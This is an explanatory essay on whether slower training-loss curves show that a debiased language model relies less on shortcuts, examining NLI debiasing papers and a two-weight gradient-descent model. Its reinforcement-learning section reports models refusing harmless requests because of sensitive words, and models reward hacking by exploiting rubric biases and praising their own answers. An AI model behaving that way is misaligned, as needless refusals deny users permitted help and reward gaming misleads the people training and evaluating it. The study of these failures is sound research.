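# Does a slower fall in training loss mean a model relies less on shortcuts?

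## Shortcuts, hard examples and training loss

Training adjusts a neural network's many numerical weights to bring its answers closer to the labels that people have attached to a set of examples. The training loss measures how far the answers are from the labels, and the loss curve plots it against training time. A network can lower its loss by learning the task, but it can also lower it substantially by picking up a shortcut, a superficial cue that happens to accompany the right label in the training data. Networks often pick up shortcuts early, so some researchers have taken a slower fall in loss as a sign that a model relies on them less (e.g. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, 2020).

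### Cross-entropy and gradient descent

A classifier outputs a probability for each possible label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability *p* that the model gives to the right one:

loss = −ln *p*

With two labels, a model that guesses gives the right label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.693. The loss falls to 0.105 at a probability of 0.9 and to 0.010 at 0.99. A confident error raises the loss much more than a confident correct answer lowers it. If the model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.9, the right label gets 0.1 and the loss is 2.303, about 22 times the loss for being right with the same confidence. The training loss is the average of the losses on each example in the training set.

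Gradient descent lowers the average loss. The gradient measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and every training step moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets how far they move. Computing the gradient on the whole training set at every step would be slow, so most training uses a batch, a small random sample of examples. An epoch is a full pass through the training set, which takes 12,250 steps with 392,000 examples and batches of 32.

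### Shortcut features and core features

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether, given the premise, the hypothesis must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or might be either (neutral). The large datasets for this task came from paid crowd workers, who wrote one hypothesis of each kind for a premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers had habits, such as using negation to write contradictions. For example, to contradict a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she was *not* taking money for them. Words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction across the data.

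A simple text classifier given only the hypothesis, without the premise, labelled 67% of the SNLI dataset correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have got 34%. On MultiNLI, a later and more varied dataset, it got about 53%. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) reproduced the pattern with a small language model trained on SNLI. The model reached 61.6% with the hypothesis alone and 89.4% with both sentences. The phrase "nobody is" occurred 1,784 times in the training hypotheses labelled contradiction and never in those with another label.

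In this task, the logical relation between the two sentences is the core feature, because it determines the label in the intended task. The negation word is a shortcut feature, because it predicts the label in the training data but not in cases that require doing the intended task. An ordinary test set won't show which feature a model relies on, because it comes from the same source as the training set and contains the same patterns. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to guessing once the shapes changed places. It had learned to use location, and nothing in the training data indicated that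 shape was the intended feature.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) point out in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that there is no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. Some researchers define a shortcut by its failure on data from a different source, others by its lack of a causal link to the label, and others by its fragility under small adversarial changes to the input. Li and colleagues see two common elements in these definitions, that a shortcut is easy to learn and that it is wrong. It is better to leave ease of learning out of the definition here, because including it would make the claim that networks learn shortcuts first partly true by definition, and no experiment could count against it.

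### Aligned, conflicting and hard examples

Given the premise "A man is asleep on a bench", the hypothesis "The man is not on a bench" is a contradiction and contains a negation, so the shortcut points to the right label and the example is aligned. The hypothesis "The man is not awake" also contains a negation but follows from the premise, so the shortcut points to a wrong label and the example is conflicting. Utama and colleagues call aligned and conflicting examples biased and anti-biased. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call them the shortcut group and the leftover group in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*.

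Examples that conflict with a shortcut can be very rare. In a widely used training split of MultiNLI, only 1,521 of 206,175 examples (less than 1%) are entailments with a negation word, according to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020).

A hard example is one whose loss stays high for a long time, whatever the reason. It may be conflicting, but it may also be mislabeled, use rare words or require difficult reasoning. The literature does not define the term consistently. Gururangan and colleagues call an example hard if their premise-blind classifier got it wrong. This definition depends on another model's failure and includes examples with no usable cue. The split was still informative, since the best of the three full models they tested scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part.

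### One average, several possible models

Suppose a task has two labels, and the shortcut indicates the right one in 90% of the examples. A model that uses only the shortcut and assigns a probability of 0.9 to the label it indicates has a loss of 0.105 on examples where the shortcut is right and 2.303 on examples where it is wrong. Its average loss is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325. This is less than half the loss of 0.693 from giving each label a probability of 0.5, even though the model has learned nothing about the task itself.

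| Model | Loss on aligned examples | Loss on conflicting examples | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Uses only the shortcut, confidence 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 |
| Uses only the shortcut, confidence 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 0.470 |
| Uses only the core feature, confidence 0.7225 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |

A shortcut-only model gets its lowest average loss at a confidence of 0.9, because that is the share of aligned examples. With more confidence, the loss on its rare errors grows enough to raise the average. The last row shows a model that ignores the shortcut and is right every time, but without much confidence. Its average loss is also 0.325, so average loss alone doesn't distinguish the two models.

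Utama and colleagues added an artificial code to 30% of the MultiNLI examples, and in most of those the code matched the correct label. Early in training, the language model BERT reached 100% accuracy on test examples with a correct code, while its accuracy on examples with a wrong code fell to almost 0%.

Measuring training loss separately on aligned and conflicting examples helps only while the two losses differ, and they may stop differing. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples, about 90% of them aligned, in which a core feature determined the label perfectly. The final training loss was around one billionth, so the model had fitted both the aligned and the conflicting examples. On new data, it classified about 90% of the aligned examples correctly but only about 30% of the conflicting ones. It had used the shortcut for the training examples where it worked and memorized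 the rest using random details specific to each example.

### Predictive, represented and used

A feature is predictive if knowing it helps to guess the label. This is a property of the data and doesn't depend on training. A feature is represented if one can recover it from the network's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations alone. A feature is used if the network's output depends on it.

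A model's reliance on a shortcut is how much its output changes when the shortcut changes and the rest of the input stays the same. For example, adding "and no square is round" to a hypothesis doesn't change whether it is true, so a model that judges the logical relation should give the same answer as before, while one that relies on negation words will shift towards predicting contradiction.

Li and colleagues put a similar idea into a formula, using pairs of inputs. For a set of pairs, let *S* be the share to which the model gives the same answer minus the share that really have the same label. They compute *S* once for pairs that differ only in the shortcut and once for pairs that differ only in the core feature, and define

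shortcut bias = (*S*<sub>core differs</sub> − *S*<sub>shortcut differs</sub>) / 2

A model that follows only the shortcut gives different answers to the two examples in every pair of the shortcut set, although their labels agree, so *S* is −1 there. On the core set, it gives both examples in every pair the same answer, although their labels differ, so *S* is +1 and the model's bias is 1. A model that follows only the core feature has an *S* of 0 on both sets and a bias of 0.

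A network can largely fail to represent a feature that predicts the label. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on pictures in which shape and colour each determined the label perfectly. In one network, colour was almost perfectly recoverable after training, while shape was harder to recover from some layers than it had been before training. In another experiment, a difficult feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network preferred an easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time. How well a feature predicts the label is therefore a poor guide to how much a network will rely on it.

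A network can represent the core feature well and still rely on a shortcut. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, with the background always matching the bird. The network got 38.4% right on the worst-scoring combination of bird and background. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it reached 94% without further training, so it had already learned to recognise the birds. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) extends the point to debiasing methods, which change the data, the weighting of examples or the objective to reduce shortcut reliance. One of the best known improved accuracy mostly by weighting the existing features better in the final layer, not by learning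 the core feature better.

Probing for a feature doesn't test whether the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased particular kinds of information from BERT's activations and measured how well it could still predict words. A probe could find the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, yet erasing that information left word prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. Erasing detailed parts of speech, which a probe recovered about as well (89.5%), cut word prediction accuracy to 12%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 56%. Training loss is even further from a test of use, because a fall in loss shows that the right label became more probable but not which feature made it so.

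### Three measures of learning speed

Learning speed is how fast the loss falls with training steps. One measure is the slope. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) runs the first 100 steps of a training job, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the loss, and counts a steeper descent as faster adaptation. Another measure is the number of steps until the loss first reaches a chosen threshold. A third is the area under the loss curve. If *L*<sub>k</sub> is the loss at step *t*<sub>k</sub>, the area is the sum of (*L*<sub>k</sub> + *L*<sub>k+1</sub>)/2 × (*t*<sub>k+1</sub> − *t*<sub>k</sub>) over all the intervals, and a smaller area means faster learning.

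The three can disagree. Here are two invented runs:

| Step | 0 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, run A | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Loss, run B | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Run A's loss initially falls nearly four times as fast as run B's. Run A also reaches a loss of 0.5 first, but run B reaches 0.2 at step 600 and run A never does. The area under the loss curve up to step 600 is 237 for run A and 289 for run B, which makes A the faster learner, but up to step 1,000 it is 361 for A and 334 for B, which makes B faster. Run A looks like a model that learned a shortcut and stalled at a loss close to 0.325, but it could equally be a model with too little capacity for the task.

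Real curves cross in this way. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, show two runs of the same image classifier whose error curves on held-out data intersect several times before ending at 24.0% and 24.4%. They conclude that comparing crossing curves directly is ill-posed, and they prefer to compare the time each run takes to reach a fixed target. They object to using the area under the curve because it rewards gains in the first stage of training, which rarely matter in practice. That objection is weaker for shortcuts, since one would expect them to show in the first stage. A more serious problem is that the area depends on where one stops measuring. *Improving Controllable Generation* (2026) reduces this dependence by averaging the area over 16 stopping points, from 25% to 100% of the run.

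Researchers apply the same kinds of measure to single examples. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) counts an example as learned at the step after which the network's prediction for it no longer changes. *Unsupervised Difficulty Estimation with Action Scores* (2020) adds up an example's loss over all epochs, which corresponds to the area under the loss curve, and suggests that the examples with the smallest totals may reveal biases in the data. A large total is harder to interpret, because examples that conflict with the shortcut and mislabelled examples can both have one.

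## The argument from a slower loss curve to less shortcut use

The argument developed over three papers on language classification, published between 2020 and 2025. All three fine-tuned BERT, a model already trained on general text, by training it further on labelled examples of one task. The loss curve was a side observation in 2020, but by 2025 it served as evidence that a debiasing method worked.

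### From early shortcuts to slow curves

Utama and colleagues wanted to reduce shortcut reliance without knowing in advance which shortcuts a dataset contained. BERT's early reliance on the artificial code suggested that a barely trained model could pick out the examples that shortcuts solve. They therefore trained a copy of BERT, the shallow model, for three epochs on only 2,000 MNLI examples. Then they trained a new BERT on the full data and weighted each example by

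weight = 1 − *p*<sub>b</sub>

where *p*<sub>b</sub> is the probability that the shallow model gives to the right label. An example with a *p*<sub>b</sub> of 0.95 gets a weight of 0.05, and one with a *p*<sub>b</sub> of 0.05 gets a weight of 0.95, so it counts 19 times as much.

Reweighting raised accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 68.6%, but accuracy on ordinary MNLI test examples fell from 84.5% to 81.4%. HANS is a test set of sentence pairs that use the same words but often differ in meaning, such as "cat caught a mouse" and "mouse caught a cat". A model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment scores about as well as guessing.

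Utama and colleagues then plotted the losses within each batch over the first 15,000 steps. The median loss fell faster in standard than in reweighted training. In standard training, the quarter of examples with the lowest losses was already below 0.1 while most losses were still high. Reweighting kept the losses closer together. They took this to mean that standard training fits certain examples faster, "possibly due to the presence of biases".

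Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) made a stronger causal claim in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*. In their account, a model first learns the words that occur most often with one label, such as negations, numbers and punctuation, and this causes the rapid early drop in the loss. The model learns the rarer and more informative words only later, which lowers the loss further.

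Zihao Li and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, applied this account to their own debiasing method. In the first epoch, the loss fell more slowly with their method than in standard training, and they cited Du and colleagues to explain the difference. They concluded that their method concentrates on hard examples, which take longer to fit, and that the slower convergence "suggests" that the model pays less attention to shortcut features.

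### How DBR works

DBR stands for divergence-based regularization. It has four steps:

1. Fine-tune an ordinary BERT on the training set. An attribution method scores how much each word contributed to the model's prediction, and the three highest-scoring words in each example become the suspected shortcuts.
2. Give only those three words to a small one-layer network and see how far they alone give away the label. This yields a shortcut score for the example.
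3. Make a second version of the example with the suspected words masked. Soft masking hides them at random, with a probability that depends on the shortcut score. Hard masking hides them in every example.
4. Train a new BERT on the usual cross-entropy loss plus a penalty for giving different outputs on the original and masked versions.

The penalty is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If *P* is the output on the original, *Q* the output on the masked version and *M* their average, then

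JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* ln(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* ln(*Q*/*M*)

with each sum running over the labels. Suppose that a model choosing between two labels gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 when it sees the word "never", and 0.5 and 0.5 when the word is hidden. The divergence is then 0.102. The model can lower it by basing its answer on the rest of the sentence, which is the intended effect, but it can also do so by becoming less confident on the original.

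The three words may not be shortcuts. After training on just 2,000 MNLI examples, the small network labelled 97.25% of 10,000 others correctly, which Zihao Li and colleagues took as proof that it captures shortcuts well. But a classifier that saw the whole hypothesis got only about 53% on MNLI, so three words should not normally be enough to predict the label so accurately. The network may have done better because it received BERT's encodings of the words, which can carry information from the rest of the input. The attribution step had also chosen the words for their influence on a prediction by a model already trained on those examples. A high score may therefore reflect the first BERT's predictions, whether or not they relied on shortcuts.

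The evaluation used two more tasks besides MNLI. In FEVER, the model decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. Its two Symmetric test sets, of 712 examples each, pair telltale words with both "supports" and "refutes", so that the words no longer give away the label. In QQP, the model decides whether two questions mean the same, and PAWS tests it on pairs with many words in common. These are the scores that Zihao Li and colleagues report, in per cent:

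| Test set | Standard BERT | Soft masking | Hard masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary | 84.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 |
| HANS | 62.4 | 68.6 | 67.4 |
| MNLI, hard part | 77.0 | 78.8 | 78.0 |
| FEVER, ordinary | 85.6 | 86.4 | 85.4 |
| FEVER Symmetric v1 | 55.1 | 59.2 | 55.1 |
| FEVER Symmetric v2 | 63.1 | 66.4 | 64.9 |
| QQP, ordinary | 91.0 | 90.7 | 90.3 |
| PAWS | 33.5 | 41.8 | 41.2 |

Soft masking improved scores on every test meant to expose shortcuts and barely lowered scores on ordinary examples. Hard masking did nearly as well on HANS and PAWS but made no difference on Symmetric v1.

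### The argument in four premises

None of the three papers sets the argument out in full. To get from a slower loss curve to a final model that relies less on shortcuts, one needs four premises:

1. The early drop in the loss under standard training comes from learning shortcuts.
2. The loss of the debiased model falls more slowly under comparable conditions.
3. Nothing but lower shortcut use explains the gap between the curves.
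4. A shortcut that the model doesn't use early in training is one it doesn't use at the end.

If the early drop came from the core feature, a slower curve could mean that the model was learning the task more slowly. If the conditions differed, or if something else about the method slowed the loss, the gap between the curves would not be evidence about shortcuts. Without the last premise, the conclusion would apply only to the part of training shown in the plot.

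The strongest version of the argument is more modest and relies mainly on the better scores on tests with conflicting examples. The slow curve only supports this evidence, by suggesting that the method acted in the phase when a model would normally pick up shortcuts. This is closer to how Zihao Li and colleagues proceed, since they report the test scores first and analyze the curve later. The premises then don't have to hold in every case, as long as a slow curve is more likely when shortcut use has fallen than when it hasn't.

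A slow loss curve is stronger evidence that a method reduces shortcut use when fewer of the methods that don't reduce it also produce slow curves. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the methods that reduce shortcut use slow the fall in loss, and that 80% of the methods that don't reduce it do too. Someone who thought a method had a 50% chance of reducing shortcut use should then raise that estimate to only 53% after seeing a slow curve. If only 10% of the ineffective methods slowed the fall in loss, the estimate should rise to 90%.

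### Does the early drop come from shortcuts?

The experiment with the artificial code is good evidence that BERT can pick up a shortcut early. Utama and colleagues repeated it with codes that matched the label in 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the coded examples. BERT relied on the code within the first 10,000 steps every time, and more clearly when the code was more reliable.

But the code can account for only part of the drop in the loss. Guessing among three labels gives a loss of 1.099. Suppose the code is right 90% of the time and, when it is wrong, points to the two other labels equally often. A model that uses only the code can then reach a loss of 0.394 at best on coded examples. Only 30% of the examples have a code, so the average loss falls by at most 0.211. If the code is right 60% of the time, the average loss falls by at most 0.045. A shortcut can therefore visibly affect a model's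 answers while barely lowering the average loss.

The paper's best evidence on natural shortcuts comes from a check on the shallow model. Utama and colleagues trained ten of these models and tested each on two groups of ordinary MNLI examples, those that a simple word-overlap classifier got right and those it got wrong. The shallow models scored 79–85% on the first group and 56–59% on the second. When they split the examples using a classifier given only the hypothesis, the scores were 72–77% and 48–50%. This suggests that BERT leaned towards both shortcuts after little training. However, guessing would give 33%, so it had also learned something that worked where each shortcut failed, either part of the intended task or some other cue.

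Du and colleagues tested the order of learning more directly. They gave every MNLI training example a shortcut score, split the examples into a high-scoring "shortcut" half and a low-scoring "hard" half, and trained BERT on one half after the other. They measured validation loss and accuracy ten times during the first epoch. When the shortcut half came first, loss fell and accuracy rose over the first five checks. Loss then rose again and accuracy fell as BERT trained on the hard half.

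They inferred that in normal training, where examples arrive in random order, the model also learns the shortcut examples first, and that this makes the training loss drop. The experiment supports this less well than it seems. Half of the shortcut score measures whether the model relied on the same words after the first epoch as at the end of training, and an example gets zero on this half if the predicted label changed in between. So an example can count as a shortcut example partly because the model settled on its prediction early, which makes it less surprising that shortcut examples are learned quickly.

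The validation set also came from the same source as the training data and contained the same shortcuts. A model would do worse on this set if it were unlearning a shortcut, but also if it were training on mislabelled or unusual examples, and the hard half could contain both kinds. Du and colleagues' general set-up kept BERT's weights fixed during the first epoch and trained only the new layers on top, so the experiment may show how those layers learn rather than how BERT learns when all its weights can change.

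Theory supports the premise under particular conditions. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a proof for a small artificial task in which the shortcut feature competes with the core feature and eventually suppresses it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows mathematically that models learn shortcuts faster early in training when the shortcuts are frequent in the data and stronger than the core feature. It is reasonable to accept that shortcuts contribute to the early drop in loss on datasets like MNLI, but neither Utama and colleagues nor Du and colleagues measured how much of the drop shortcuts cause.

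### What the DBR curves compare

Zihao Li and colleagues trained the debiased model for 12 epochs, but their loss curves cover only the first. They plot one average for all examples instead of separating aligned from conflicting ones, so the plot could look the same if the method slowed learning on both groups equally. They also have no matched control, such as a run that masks three random words in each example and applies the same penalty. Without one, we can't tell how much of the delay comes from targeting shortcuts and how much from the penalty itself or from the batch size, which was 32 for the ordinary BERT and 18 for the debiased one.

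The standard model's loss curve and test scores may come from different training runs. *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reported scores for a standard BERT on five of the same test sets. Four of the five scores are identical to those in the DBR table, including the 62.4% on HANS and the 55.1% on Symmetric v1. If the DBR table reuses the earlier scores, the loss curve comes from a different run than they do.

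Hard masking could have been a useful test because it left the score on Symmetric v1 unchanged. If its loss also fell more slowly on FEVER, the slower curve came with no improvement on that test. Zihao Li and colleagues plot hard masking, but in their discussion they compare standard training only with "our proposed method" and do not distinguish the two kinds of masking. They do not name the dataset in the discussion or the caption. If the curves come from MNLI, the relevant score is the one on HANS, which hard masking did improve.

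Even a clear counterexample on Symmetric v1 would need some caution, because the 4.1-point gap between soft and hard masking is only about 29 of the 712 examples, and the table doesn't include the spread over repeated runs. Hard masking also gained 1.8 points on Symmetric v2, so we can't say it had no effect on FEVER.

The reweighted curves of Utama and colleagues are more informative because they show the spread of losses as well as the middle. A quarter of the examples are learned quickly and most are learned slowly, as one would expect if a shortcut solved only some of them. But the percentiles only rank examples by loss, so the fastest quarter might contain the aligned examples or just short sentences with an obvious answer. Reweighting also slows the learning of many examples by design, because it reduces their contribution to each training step. An example with a weight of 0.05 contributes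 a twentieth of its usual gradient, whatever feature the model would have used to solve it.

The modest version of the argument relies on the conflicting tests, which have a similar weakness. Du and colleagues developed a debiasing method that softens the training labels so that the model aims for less confident answers on examples with a high shortcut score. It raised accuracy on HANS from 52.17% to 58.03%. They then assigned the shortcut scores to the wrong examples at random and trained again. Accuracy on HANS still rose to 55.28%, more than half of the original gain, even though the scores no longer indicated which examples contained shortcuts. On the hard part of MNLI, accuracy with the random scores fell from 75.38% to 73.66%, below standard training. A general change in training can therefore raise the score on one conflicting test. If the same change might also slow the fall in loss,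 a slow curve does little to confirm that shortcuts played a role.

### From early training to the final model

Utama and colleagues also ran an experiment that counts against the fourth premise. Reweighting throws away useful information along with the shortcuts, so they tried returning the lost weight gradually. They raised the shallow model's probabilities to a power α and rescaled them to add up to 1. At step *t* of a run with *T* steps,

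α = 1 − (1 − *a*) × *t*/*T*

so α starts at 1 and ends at a chosen value *a*. If *a* is 1, the weights never change. If *a* is 0, the probabilities end up equal for all labels and so do the weights of all examples, as in standard training.

In a task with two labels, take one example to whose right label the shallow model gives 0.95, and another to whose right label it gives 0.05. Their weights change as follows:

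| α | Weight at *p*<sub>b</sub> = 0.95 | Weight at *p*<sub>b</sub> = 0.05 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 to 19 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1 to 4.4 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |

Utama and colleagues trained models on QQP, tested them on PAWS, and averaged the scores over several runs. The PAWS scores fell as they lowered *a*. The trade-off remained reasonable down to about 0.6, but at 0 the models scored at the same level as with standard training. They concluded that a model can still learn shortcuts from examples it sees at the very end of training.

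The runs begin in almost the same way. A tenth of the way through training, the example with a *p*<sub>b</sub> of 0.95 has a weight of 0.05 if *a* is 1 and 0.066 if *a* is 0. The early loss curves should therefore be nearly indistinguishable, although Utama and colleagues did not plot them for this experiment. But one setting keeps most of the improvement on PAWS and the other loses it, so a loss curve that stops after the first epoch can't show whether the improvement will last.

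A model can also start with shortcuts and end up relying on them less. As one of their comparison methods, Du and colleagues sorted the training data so that the model saw the examples most easily solved by a shortcut before the harder ones. Compared with random order, this raised BERT's accuracy from 52.17% to 56.39% on HANS and from 75.38% to 76.97% on the hard part of MNLI, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary examples from 84.20% to 81.03%. If shortcut examples are as easy to learn as Du and colleagues hold, this order should make the early loss fall especially fast. The final model still did better where shortcuts fail.

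He et al. found something similar with a method that moves part of the label to an extra dummy class whenever an ordinary BERT is more than 90% confident. Accuracy rose more slowly early in training, on both ordinary and challenging examples, and they attributed this to the method preventing the model from learning spurious correlations. But the method worked best when they used standard training for the first two epochs before switching it on. The final model then scored 60.3% on Symmetric v1, compared with 57.7% when they used the method throughout and 57.8% when they used standard training for the last two epochs instead of the first two.

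The gap of 2.6 points is only about 19 examples, too few to conclude that early shortcut learning helps. Returning to standard training for the last two epochs did no harm here, which fits poorly with the experiment by Utama and colleagues, although the tasks and methods differ and Utama and colleagues restored the weights over the whole run. Still, the version of the method with ordinary early training had the best final score, the opposite of what one would predict from the first two epochs.

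There is also a case for the premise. If a shortcut fits most examples early in training, the gradients from those examples become small, which leaves a weaker signal for learning the core feature later. Keeping the shortcut out at the start could therefore have lasting benefits, although the model could still learn it later in training.

### Reward curves in reinforcement learning

A related argument has appeared in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to produce more of those that score well. A rising reward curve then corresponds to a falling loss curve. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied language models during training to refuse harmful requests. They examined two shortcuts: refusing because of the standard formatting around a request, and refusing because the request contains a sensitive word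 such as "exploit", even if the request is harmless.

In a run without debiasing, the reward rose rapidly in the first 40 steps, when Liu and colleagues say the model relied on formatting. They say it relied on sensitive words from steps 40 to 100. After step 100, the reward levelled off near its maximum of 1.0 and the training signal became very weak. With their debiasing method, the reward kept varying between about 0.85 and 0.95, which they say allows further improvement instead of "premature convergence to superficial shortcuts".

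This resembles the argument from loss curves, but Liu and colleagues tracked two measures besides the reward. One was the template gap, their term for how much worse the model defended against harmful requests without the usual formatting. The other was how often the model refused harmless requests. In the first 40 steps of the standard run, both rose along with the reward. Between steps 40 and 100, the template gap narrowed while refusals of harmless requests kept rising and the reward stayed almost flat. With the reward curve alone, they could not have detected the change from one shortcut to the other.

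The continuing variation in reward is weaker evidence. The training algorithm compares several answers to the same request, and the model learns from the differences in their rewards. If all the answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them, whether it used a shortcut or understood the request. The debiasing method also adds harmless requests that contain sensitive words, and rewards the model for helping with them. For the models with 7 billion weights, the training set had 400 harmful requests and 220 of these harmless ones. A model that still failed on some of the added requests would have a lower and more variable reward even if it relied on formatting as much as before.

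The template gap gives another reason not to judge the final model by its early behaviour. In the debiased run, the gap first rose to a peak of about 65, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the model temporarily shifting its reliance from sensitive words to formatting. The gap fell below the standard run's only after a second part of the method, which hides the formatting from the model, took effect.

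*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) detects shortcut use by comparing a reward that has a known bias built in with a clean one. It does not rely on the shape of the training curve, on the ground that judging noisy curves by eye is not reproducible. Shortcut use is dated to the point where the biased reward diverges from the clean one and the shortcut also becomes common among high-scoring answers. Models tended to exploit a bias towards a certain tone or certain words early in training, but praised their own answers only later, so the early part of the reward curve would miss that shortcut.

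## Why networks often learn shortcut features first

The argument's first premise is that the early drop in loss comes from learning shortcuts. Gradient descent changes a weight more when doing so lowers the current average loss more, so the weight on a strong signal that is right for most examples can grow faster than the weight on a weaker signal that is right for all of them. A model with only two weights can show how this happens and how long it lasts.

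### A model with two weights

Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and every example has two inputs. The core input equals the label. The shortcut input has a size of 3, and its sign agrees with the label in 90% of the examples. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

output = *w*<sub>c</sub> × core input + *w*<sub>s</sub> × shortcut input

A positive output predicts +1 and a negative one predicts −1. The output times the label is the margin *m*, which is positive when the prediction is right:

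- aligned examples: *m* = *w*<sub>c</sub> + 3*w*<sub>s</sub>
- conflicting examples: *m* = *w*<sub>c</sub> − 3*w*<sub>s</sub>

A logistic model gives the right label a probability of 1/(1 + e<sup>−*m*</sup>), so the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e<sup>−*m*</sup>).

Both weights start at zero, so every margin is 0 and every loss is 0.693. A small increase in a margin then lowers the loss by half as much. Raising the core weight increases every margin equally, so gradient descent raises it at a rate of 0.5. Raising the shortcut weight adds three times as much to the aligned margins but subtracts three times as much from the conflicting ones, so its rate is 0.5 × (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3) = 1.2. The shortcut weight therefore grows 2.4 times as fast, although the core input is the better predictor. If the shortcut input had size 1, its weight would grow at a rate of 0.4, slower than the core weight.

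The aligned margins therefore grow at a rate of 0.5 + 3 × 1.2 = 4.1, while the conflicting margins change at a rate of 0.5 − 3 × 1.2 = −3.1. Half of each, with the sign reversed, is the rate at which the loss changes:

| Examples | Initial change in loss | Without the shortcut input |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | −2.05 | −0.25 |
| Conflicting | +1.55 | −0.25 |
| Average | −1.69 | −0.25 |

The average loss starts to fall nearly seven times as fast with the shortcut as without it. The shortcut weight accounts for 1.44 of the 1.69, or 85%. In this model the first premise is true, and removing the shortcut slows the initial fall in loss.

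The advantage doesn't last. The next table follows both models further with very small steps, where time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps:

| Time | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Aligned loss | Conflicting loss | Average loss | Average loss without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 1.43 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
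| 2 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 1.49 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 1.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.48 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.115 | 0.107 |
| 100 | 3.99 | 0.38 | 0.006 | 0.056 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

For the model with the shortcut, the loss on conflicting examples more than doubles before it starts to fall, and the model misclassifies these examples until shortly before time 10. By then, the model without the shortcut has a slightly lower average loss and a core weight of 2.18, compared with 1.48 for the model with the shortcut. The shortcut slows the core weight's growth because the model has already fitted the aligned examples, so the growth has to come mainly from the 10% that conflict.

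### Early speed and the final solution

The core weight in this model keeps growing as long as training continues, while the shortcut weight settles near 0.37. Predictions depend only on the relative size of the two, so the shortcut gradually loses influence.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves a general result that explains this. When a linear model can classify every training example correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the largest-margin solution. This solution makes the smallest margin as large as possible relative to the overall size of the weights. In the two-weight model, any weight on the shortcut reduces the margin of the conflicting examples, which have the smallest margin. The largest-margin solution therefore gives the shortcut no weight.

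Training approaches the largest-margin solution extremely slowly. Soudry and colleagues showed that the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the training time, while the distance to that solution shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln *t*. In the two-weight model, the shortcut's contribution to the output falls to about 20% of the core feature's by time 400, when the average loss is around 0.0025. It doesn't fall to 10% until about time 98,000, and the accompanying drop in loss, to around 0.00001, would be too small to notice on a loss curve.

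In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied the same kind of model with a shortcut of variable size. In their simulations, the shortcut's share of the weights seemed to level off above zero, and at a higher level when the shortcut agreed with the label more often. They proved that the share in fact keeps shrinking, but more slowly when the correlation is stronger. In practice, training stops long before the share becomes negligible.

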